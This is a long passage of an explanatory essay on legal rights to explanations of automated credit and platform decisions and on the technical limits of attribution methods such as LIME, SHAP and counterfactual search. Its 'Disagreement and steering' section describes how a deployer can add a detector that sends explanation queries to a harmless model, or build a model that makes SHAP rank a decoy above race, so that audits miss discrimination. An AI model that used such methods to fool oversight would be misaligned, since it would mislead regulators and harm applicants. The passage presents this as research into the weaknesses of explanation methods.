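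The CJEU ruled that an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court, which is the forum in Bovens's terms, can therefore see more than the applicant, but this protects the applicant only if the authority has the time and skill to use its access.

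### Four cases against SCHUFA

Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused most German civil courts of carrying on as before after these rulings and finding new arguments for their old position. The older case law treated an agency's algorithm and weighting as trade secrets. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, traced that case law to a 2014 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) held that the score did not count as a decision merely because it might have influenced a bank.

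On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four claims against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) recounts the facts of the first. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of his scores that it had passed to its customers over the past year, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history. The scores sent to one bank in response to its enquiries put the probability that he would pay at anywhere from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain in its letter why the figures varied. He sued for an explanation, and the Dresden appeal court ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weighting of the criteria that most strongly influenced his score.

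SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments where they had gone against it. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that all four cases must be heard again in Dresden. The Dresden appeal court had wrongly treated it as irrelevant whether the score had actually harmed the claimant. Under Article 22 a score must significantly affect the person, and the Federal Court of Justice held that it does so only if another company relies decisively on it when making, performing or ending a contract. The judges also found two of the demands too vague, one for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and the other for the score's "informative value".

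The court's reasons help claimants far more than the result suggests. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the court gave almost identical reasons in all four cases and rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. A court or authority must weigh the trade secret against the claimant's interest, as the CJEU had required.

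Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate if a score did decide the matter. Listing the types of data and grading each from "++" to "–" does not explain them. SCHUFA would have to give its criteria for those grades and say how it weights the types of data against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles such as the spread of scores. It would not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. Nor does the GDPR require it to show that its scoring model is scientifically sound.

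The judges also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Rejected customers can rarely find out how a bank made its decision, so they only have to show that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that the company decided against them at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut the presumption. Six appeal courts, including Nuremberg's, had required more proof. SCHUFA's supporters had cited banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the judges replied that this duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

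Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get the fuller explanation only once they have lost a loan or a flat. She argues that the court has reduced a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The "base score" raises a related problem. SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the people it describes and doesn't pass it on. If that is true, no company relied on it, so nobody has a right to have it explained.

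Hubrig's objection has merit, although the court's reading fits the text of Article 15, which ties the information to automated decisions. The restriction does little harm to someone who wants to correct an error, because anyone can ask for a copy of their data without first being turned down. It matters more for planning, which Vredenburgh considers one purpose of explanations. Someone who hopes to apply for a loan next year may want to know now how much a long credit history will count.

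The rulings concern a scoring model that SCHUFA began replacing in spring 2026, but the GDPR provisions they interpret also apply to the new model and to other credit agencies. A new scoring provision in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was due to apply alongside them from 20 November 2026.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest penalty in this area is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts. The summary by the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB), *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists Articles 13 and 22 as the legal bases. Article 13 requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data.

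The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended accounts for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority classed these decisions as automated because no human was involved, and as significant because a blocked driver cannot earn money on the platform. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

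Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against the fine, so no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company calls the fine disproportionate and maintains that its policies include human review. The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

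The authority objected to Uber deciding without a human and telling drivers too little about automated decisions in general, not to Uber giving a driver a bad explanation. Even if Uber had explained each deactivation perfectly, it would still have needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 to decide without a human. The case is therefore better evidence of how seriously regulators take the ban than of what they expect an individual explanation to contain.

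### When a person takes the final decision

Article 22 leaves an obvious way out. If a loan officer reads Ana's score, considers her file and really does make up his own mind, the decision does not rest solely on automated processing, and the right that CK won does not apply. (What such human involvement achieves is a question about oversight rather than explanation.)

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right extends to most of the uses listed in the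 Act's Annex III, though not to critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, so Ana's lender would be covered.

Whether the right applies yet is debatable. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both Article 86 and the duties on Annex III systems. The EU has since adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which moves the high-risk obligations for these systems to December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the exact date as 2 December.

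SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read by itself, it has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Both readings seem defensible, so a cautious lender would prepare explanations now.

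Ana may not need the AI Act if she lives in the EU and wants an ordinary consumer loan. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. This includes the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision, and the right to ask for a review. The lender cannot avoid this duty by adding a loan officer, because the right applies even if the assessment is only partly automated.

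In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions to a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

### American reasons for refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. A lender that turns down a consumer must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't say only that she didn't meet the required score or its internal standards.

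The official commentary on Regulation B limits how much a lender has to say. It states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Ana's notice could read "level of debt; length of credit history" without telling her that fixing either would have been enough. Ben's could list all three of his missing facts without telling him that he needs only two of them.

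The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the commentary allows various methods of selecting them. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and picks the factors where she falls furthest short. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose that, among those who just passed at Ana's lender, 90% had low debt and 20% had a long history. At 2 points per fact, the averages are 1.8 for debt and 0.4 for history, so debt comes first among her reasons. If 40% of all applicants have low debt and 60% have a long history, the second method gives averages of 0.8 and 1.2, and her short history comes first. Ana would see both reasons either way, but with forty features instead of three, the choice of method could determine which reasons appear in the notice.

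The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender cannot just tick the nearest box on the regulator's sample form if that box does not describe the real reason. These circulars are only guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them, but Regulation B itself makes no exception for complex algorithms.

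Some states have gone beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems, SB 24-205, broadly covered consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. After an adverse decision, deployers were to state the principal reasons, how and how much the system had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had used. The legislature delayed the act from February to June 2026 and then returned to the subject with SB 26-189, so readers can no longer rely on the 2024 text for what deployers in Colorado have to do.

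California's privacy regulator has rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and healthcare. If a person asks, the business must tell her how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and what decision followed. It can leave out trade secrets. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The state's privacy act exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, which puts much ordinary lending, probably including Ana's loan, outside these rules.

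### Britain after Article 22

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most circumstances, though Article 22B still tightly restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and on these safeguards.

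"Information about decisions" is vaguer than the CJEU's "procedure and principles actually applied". The UK has kept the right of access, and its courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret that right, but they don't have to follow the judgment.

| Law | Who must explain | What the person can learn | Single outcome or system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that take significant, solely automated decisions, including agencies whose scores are decisive | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Both |
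| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders whose assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision | Both |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mainly the outcome |
| US Regulation B | Lenders, with or without a learned system | The specific principal reasons for refusal | The outcome |
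| California's rules | Businesses that replace human judgement in significant decisions | How the technology processed their information, and the result | Both |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | The outcome, in terms still to be settled |

### Causes for the applicant, justification for the regulator

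These laws favour one of the four answers Ana might get, the one that names the inputs that made the difference. Regulation B requires almost nothing else. The CJEU also requires some account of how the computation ran, covering its principles but not its arithmetic. A lender could meet both requirements by giving Ana its two-out-of-three rule and the facts on her file. Article 86 of the AI Act also requires an explanation of what the humans did with the output.

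None of the laws requires the lender to tell Ana how training gave a long credit history its 2 points. The German judgments come closest, because they require SCHUFA to explain how it arrives at its grades. Rijo reports that the court described the method as matching a person's data against groups of people who had similar data in the past. A truthful account of the grades may therefore have to mention those groups.

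The explanations applicants receive mostly don't justify the decision. The commentary on Regulation B says that a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see how it relates to repayment, but the lender doesn't have to explain the relationship. The German judges likewise refused to interpret the GDPR as granting a right to evidence of scientific soundness.

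Other provisions do require lenders and agencies to provide justification, but not to the consumer. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully and fairly. German law, as quoted by the CJEU, has permitted lenders to use a score only if the underlying data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. Regulators and courts can enforce these duties without Ana seeing the evidence. None of these laws clearly requires lenders to give consumers the kind of justification that Górski proposes.

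No law in the table excuses a deployer from explaining a decision because its model is too complex, and the CJEU expressly rejects that excuse. Deployers can limit what they say in other ways, by involving a person in the decision, invoking trade secrecy, or disputing that the score had a significant effect, although in the EU each of these now works less well than it did in 2022. But a lender cannot limit its explanation on the ground that it is unable to find out why its network refused Ana. It has to find a method that identifies the real reasons, or use a model simple enough not to need one.

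## Can the inputs that produced a decision be identified?

Suppose that Ana's lender replaces its formula with a neural network that nobody can read. The lender can still feed the network any applicant's data, real or invented, and see the output. The best-known methods for explaining individual decisions change the inputs, observe how the output responds and condense the results into a short statement about Ana. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the network has learned the lender's old rule, which approves anyone with at least two of the three facts.

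### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people, for example, that the lender refused them on an income of £30,000 and would have approved them on £45,000. To find such statements, they turn the training procedure around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas their search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the applicant. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

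λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the altered applicant, y′ is the score she wanted, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one, x. The program raises λ, the weight on reaching the wanted score, until the score is close enough to y′. It then repeats the search from other random starting points, because a single search can get stuck on a poor answer. Different starting points can also lead to different good answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several.

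For Ana, the search could return either low debt or a long credit history, and for Ben any of his three pairs of changes.

When features have units, someone has to choose how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few features. They tested it on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, searching for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with above-average prospects, an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the two distances gave different answers, both true of the same network. With plain squared distances, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score.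 With the suggested distance, it cut the exam score to 34 and left the grade average unchanged.

For the black students in this example, the search also changed their race to white, which proves that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome. So Ana's lender cannot clear itself of discrimination by pointing out that its letters mention only debt.

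The search treats features as independent, although in practice they often change together. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption for people checking their files for errors, since a wrong entry for debt needn't make any other entry wrong. The assumption is harder to defend for people making plans. Ana might use her savings to pay off her debt, and a lender that also looked at savings might then refuse her because they were too low.

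### Fitting a simple formula nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a model in the neighbourhood of one case with a formula simple enough to read. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies z of the applicant x.
2. Ask the model for its output f(z) on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like her.
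4. Fit a linear formula g, using only a few features, that makes Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, a program sorted messages from online discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and were unrelated to religion. Developers of such a program would want to know this, but they could not learn it from the accuracy figure.

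With three yes-or-no facts there are eight possible applicants, so we can fit Ana's formula by hand. If σ is tiny, the fit depends only on Ana and the three applicants who differ from her in one fact. Losing her income would make no difference, since the lender refuses her anyway, while gaining either of the other facts would get her the loan. The coefficients are therefore 0 for income and 1 each for low debt and long history. If σ is huge, all eight applicants count equally and all three coefficients are 1/2. Depending on σ, which Ana will never see, the lender could tell her either that her income made no difference or that it counted as much as her debt.

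Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest reporting how well the formula fits, but this has limited value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which the measure of fit stayed almost constant while the attributions changed.

### Sharing out the difference

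Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, and called the result SHAP. The simplest version starts from a comparison applicant and switches her features to Ana's values one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in output when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over every possible order. As a formula, the score of feature i is

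φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features other than i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and compare Ana with someone who lacks only sufficient income. The lender approves that person and refuses Ana, so the scores have to add up to −1. There are six possible orders:

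| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Income, history, debt | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Debt, income, history | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Debt, history, income | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| History, income, debt | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| History, debt, income | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | +1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |

Income earns some credit because in two of the orders it briefly rescues the application. With other comparison applicants, the same calculation gives different scores:

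| Ana compared with an applicant who has | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Low debt and a long history only | +1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Sufficient income and low debt only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| None of the facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The last row contains only zeros because the lender refuses both applicants, so there is no difference to divide. The comparison applicant is a foil in Lipton's sense, and the answer to "why me rather than her?" depends on which applicant is chosen as the foil. When Ben is compared with someone who has all three facts, he gets −1/3 for each, so he learns no more about what he needs than he would from a list of reasons.

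Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score 0, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This result determines how to divide the difference for a given v, but it doesn't determine which v to choose.

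In practice, programs average over many comparison applicants, usually drawn from the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to fill in the features not yet switched to Ana's values. The first draws them from the whole comparison group, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The second draws them only from people who match Ana on the features already switched, so it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. The two methods give the same scores only if the features are independent, and features in credit files rarely are.

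American lenders have faced this problem before. For a linear score with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Under Regulation B, the same subtraction ranked Ana's debt first against one comparison group and her short history first against another.

### Reading too much into a score

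Someone who receives such scores will want to know whether a higher income would help if income has a negative score, or whether the network ignored race if race has a score of zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for many methods and models, the scores are not enough to answer such questions.

Their theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if an applicant's scores always add up to the model's output for her minus its average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem therefore covers SHAP but not LIME. It also covers integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a comparison point to the applicant.

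Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user considers two rival claims about how the output behaves when one feature moves a little way from the applicant's value, for instance that it rises with income and that it falls. She sees only the attributions and has to decide whether to reject the first claim. Specificity is her chance of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is measured on the model that is hardest for her. Someone who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. Every way of guessing without looking at the model gives a total of exactly 1. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method,

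specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the attributions beats guessing.

A model with one feature, income, shows why. Completeness forces the income score to equal the applicant's output minus the average output. If her output is 0.4 and the average is 0.6, income scores −0.2, whether the output rises or falls with income around her. The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any chosen score, the model can be changed elsewhere so that the average produces that score. Two models that respond to her income in opposite ways can therefore give her identical attributions.

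The theorem applies only to models that are flexible enough to bend like this, as neural networks are, and whose features take more than a few values. This excludes linear models and Ana's three yes-or-no facts. The theorem also describes the worst case for the user, and models trained on real data may be better behaved.

To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They took 20 examples from each dataset and raised and lowered one feature at a time to see how the networks' outputs changed. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and which features affected it most. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data like a lender's, though not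 reliably, and on images every method did about as badly as guessing. This largely answers the objection, at least for small networks and these two questions.

A more direct approach is to change the feature and look. Suppose we know that the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, and we want to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability at least

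1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, the feature may change by 5%, and we care about changes of 1% in the output, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. SHAP also queries the model, but it mixes in outputs for people unlike Ana and keeps only one number per feature. Direct querying takes many more queries when many features can change together. With ten features and the same percentages, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

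### What one true counterfactual rules out

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of querying the model directly, so it is true, but it may reveal little about other cases. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other cases that the recipient could not already rule out from the decision itself. If a loan applicant knows only that the model could be any decision tree, however deep, an ordinary counterfactual rules out nothing beyond the one case it describes. She may learn that the lender would have approved her on £45,000, but it might still have refused her on £46,000. SHAP values are also uninformative about such trees, and receiving any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

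The same methods become informative if she knows the tree is shallow. A counterfactual is also informative for complex models if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because then she knows no smaller change would have worked, but the usual search programs don't guarantee this.

This standard is demanding because an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can still help find bugs. For Ana, the result mainly shows that acting on a counterfactual means trusting the model to be fairly regular. If the lender built the network so that a higher income never lowers the score, it can support that trust by saying so in the letter. Approval at £45,000 then also means approval at £46,000.

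### Advice that has to jump

Explanations used as advice face a further conflict, between providing recourse and being robust. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022), an attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that the person can make and that would get her what she wants. It is robust if it changes smoothly from one person to the next, so that near-identical people get near-identical advice. The paper proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

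The main example came from one author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch rail card. A program accepts a photo if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the background is slightly lighter than the person, the applicant should lighten it further, and if it's slightly darker, she should darken it. In a series of photos that runs gradually from one case to the other, advice that changes smoothly has to pass from "lighten" to "darken" through "change nothing", which it reaches at a photo for which either change would have worked. On a rejected photo of this kind, none of LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods identified a change that would help.

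Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they must sometimes change abruptly between nearly identical applicants. Ana is at a point where this happens. If the lender measured debt and credit history on fine scales, an applicant slightly nearer the debt limit would be told only about her debt, while a nearly identical applicant would be told only about her credit history. Each might reasonably suspect that the lender had treated her differently. Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over robustness and suggest listing several or all of the available options rather than one. The lender could easily list Ana's two options.

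### Disagreement and steering

Researchers knew by the early 2020s that these methods often disagree. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) applied several of them to the same models and got substantially different attributions, which practitioners had no reliable way to reconcile. Dylan Slack and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a deployer could make these methods produce explanations that hide a model's bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that LIME and SHAP query the model with altered applicant data, which tends to look unlike real data. The deployer adds a detector that recognizes these queries and sends them to a harmless model. The explanations then look fair while the biased model continues to discriminate against real applicants.

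A model can still be built so that some explanation methods misidentify the inputs behind its decisions. In one experiment in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), SHAP ranked a decoy feature first in 87% of explanations of such a model and race first in only 4%. A method proposed in the same paper ranked race first in 90.5%, so this attack does not defeat every method.

A deployer can steer an explanation without falsifying it. If Ana's lender would rather not discuss credit history, it can compare her with an applicant who has sufficient income, low debt and a short history. Her debt then gets the whole −1 and her history gets 0, and every number in the letter is correct. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations of this kind fail to serve their purpose when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The freedom to choose a comparison seems a good reason to agree,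 at least when the lender makes the choice alone.

Explanations can vary even when nobody is trying to mislead. When a model has many features, programs can't try every order of switching them, so they sample some of the orders. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured the resulting variation. It reran the same procedure on the same model and the same refused credit applicant, and different features ranked highest, even though the model was highly confident in the refusal. Taking more samples should reduce this variation, so a lender has little excuse for it.

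How developers prepared the data mattered less in one test. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared attributions before and after sorting numerical inputs into a few bins. With three bins, a typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. For LIME with five or more bins, the shift was no larger than the difference between two runs on the same data. The top of the ranking never changed, so a refusal letter that gave only the top few reasons would have been the same.

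The choice of model has a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed with each other, while tree-based and linear models often did not. Retraining alone can also change the attributions. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read heart traces, attributions from equally good networks trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52.

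The explanations may still be accurate. Two models can agree on every case in a dataset but compute their answers differently, and faithful explanations of them should then differ too. Ana is entitled to an explanation of the model that refused her, even if another model would also have refused her. But the finding is a reason not to treat an attribution as a fact about borrowers in general. *Explainable AI needs formalization* raises the similar problem that Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations all give importance to some features that have no statistical association with the outcome. A model may use such a feature to cancel out noise in another one. In that case the feature did contribute to the refusal, but it would be a mistake to infer that it predicts repayment on its own.

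### When input-level explanation works

A lender or a court with access to the model that made the decision can still learn a good deal by changing the inputs. It should first run Ana's file and confirm that the model refuses her. To guard against the kind of trick that Slack and colleagues described, it can test realistic applicants and compare the model's outputs with decisions the lender actually issued. But as Ben's case showed, even unlimited queries won't reveal whether the program read his credit history.

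Any explanation that uses scores also needs to include the comparison behind them. Ana can't interpret a score of −1/2 for debt until she knows that the other applicant had all three facts. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attributions, arguing that every attribution method relies on assumptions. A refusal letter has no room for ten items, but the lender can write "compared with applicants we only just approved" and keep the remaining details on file for a regulator.

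The number of inputs matters as well. Suppose the lender's network used forty yes-or-no facts. Testing every change of up to three facts would take 10,700 queries, which a computer can run quickly. If none of the changes to one or two facts worked and one of the changes to three did, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that three was the minimum. That would be a counterfactual with the guarantee that ordinary searches lack. Testing every combination of forty facts would take about a trillion queries. The inputs also have to mean something to the person, as debt does and a single pixel doesn't. (Editing the prompt of a language model raises difficulties of its own.)

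Finally, the question has to be precise enough for a query to answer. One query can answer "Would you have approved me without the debt that belongs to somebody else?", and Ana needs that answer to contest the refusal. "How important was my debt?" is too vague because it specifies neither the comparison nor the range of changes. The CJEU suggested a counterfactual of roughly the first kind for CK. A lender can provide one even if nobody there can interpret the network. Describing the principles that the network applies to everyone is harder, and even a collection of answers about individual applicants does not provide such a description.

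## Can an explanation be both short enough to follow and true to the system?

The lender's program code and fitted parameters already give a complete description of what its network does for everyone. Anyone with a computer could use them to compute the network's decision on any applicant, but nobody could learn much by reading them. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, contains 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, or 14 years of reading.

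Suzuki and Wang prove that sometimes no shorter description can do the same job. According to their theorem, if a system performs well in a complex environment, its explanation can't be both interpretable and completely faithful. Unlike the theorems about feature attributions, this one covers explanations in any form, including plain text.

### The theorem

Suppose a system gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) when it receives an input x. A system without randomness gives one output a probability of 1.

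Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is lower for better systems. Perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the system, given input x, assigns to the output y that the environment requires, such as the right answer to a question. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits.

The complexity of the environment here means its Kolmogorov complexity. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The digits 01 repeated a million times have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A typical string of two million random bits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

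They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. Interpretability is harder to define, so they use shortness instead. A short explanation can still be baffling, but nobody can follow one that takes years to read, so ruling out short, faithful explanations is enough to prove the result.

The theorem states that

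E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2 log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here E is the average over inputs X and their correct outputs Y, ℓ(X) is the length in bits of the explanation for input X, and c is the same constant for every system. If we ignore the small terms, log-perplexity plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the correct output given the input. When that complexity is high, either the system performs badly or its explanation is long.

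The proof builds a program that prints the right output, y, from the explanation, a codeword for y and a fixed decoder. The program can recover the system's probabilities from the explanation. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard technique, uses these probabilities to give every output a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. The codeword for y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The term with 2 log in it accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

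For example, suppose the right answer to a question is a particular string of 1,000 bits with no pattern. A system that always gives this answer has a log-perplexity of 0, so a completely faithful explanation needs about 980 bits, or 140 characters of plain text, if we ignore the constant. Now suppose the right answer is whatever comes up in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The best any system can do is give every sequence the same probability. Its log-perplexity is 1,000 bits, which already matches the complexity, and one sentence can explain the system completely. Randomness alone therefore never makes a long explanation necessary, which happens only when the environment contains a complicated pattern that the system has captured.

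### Does it apply to a refused loan?

Suzuki and Wang state their theorem for the system's behaviour on one input at a time, but the inequality places no real limit on how short Ana's explanation can be. Her lender's output is either yes or no, and a very short program can print either word, so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant.

If the network is certain to refuse Ana, the single word "refused" is a completely faithful explanation by this definition, because it gives the probability of both possible outputs. But the definition concerns only what the system outputs, and Ana wants to know what produced the refusal. Suzuki and Wang point out that one could count the system's internal states as part of its output. The theorem would then cover explanations of how the computation ran, but Ana doesn't need a complete record of every step.

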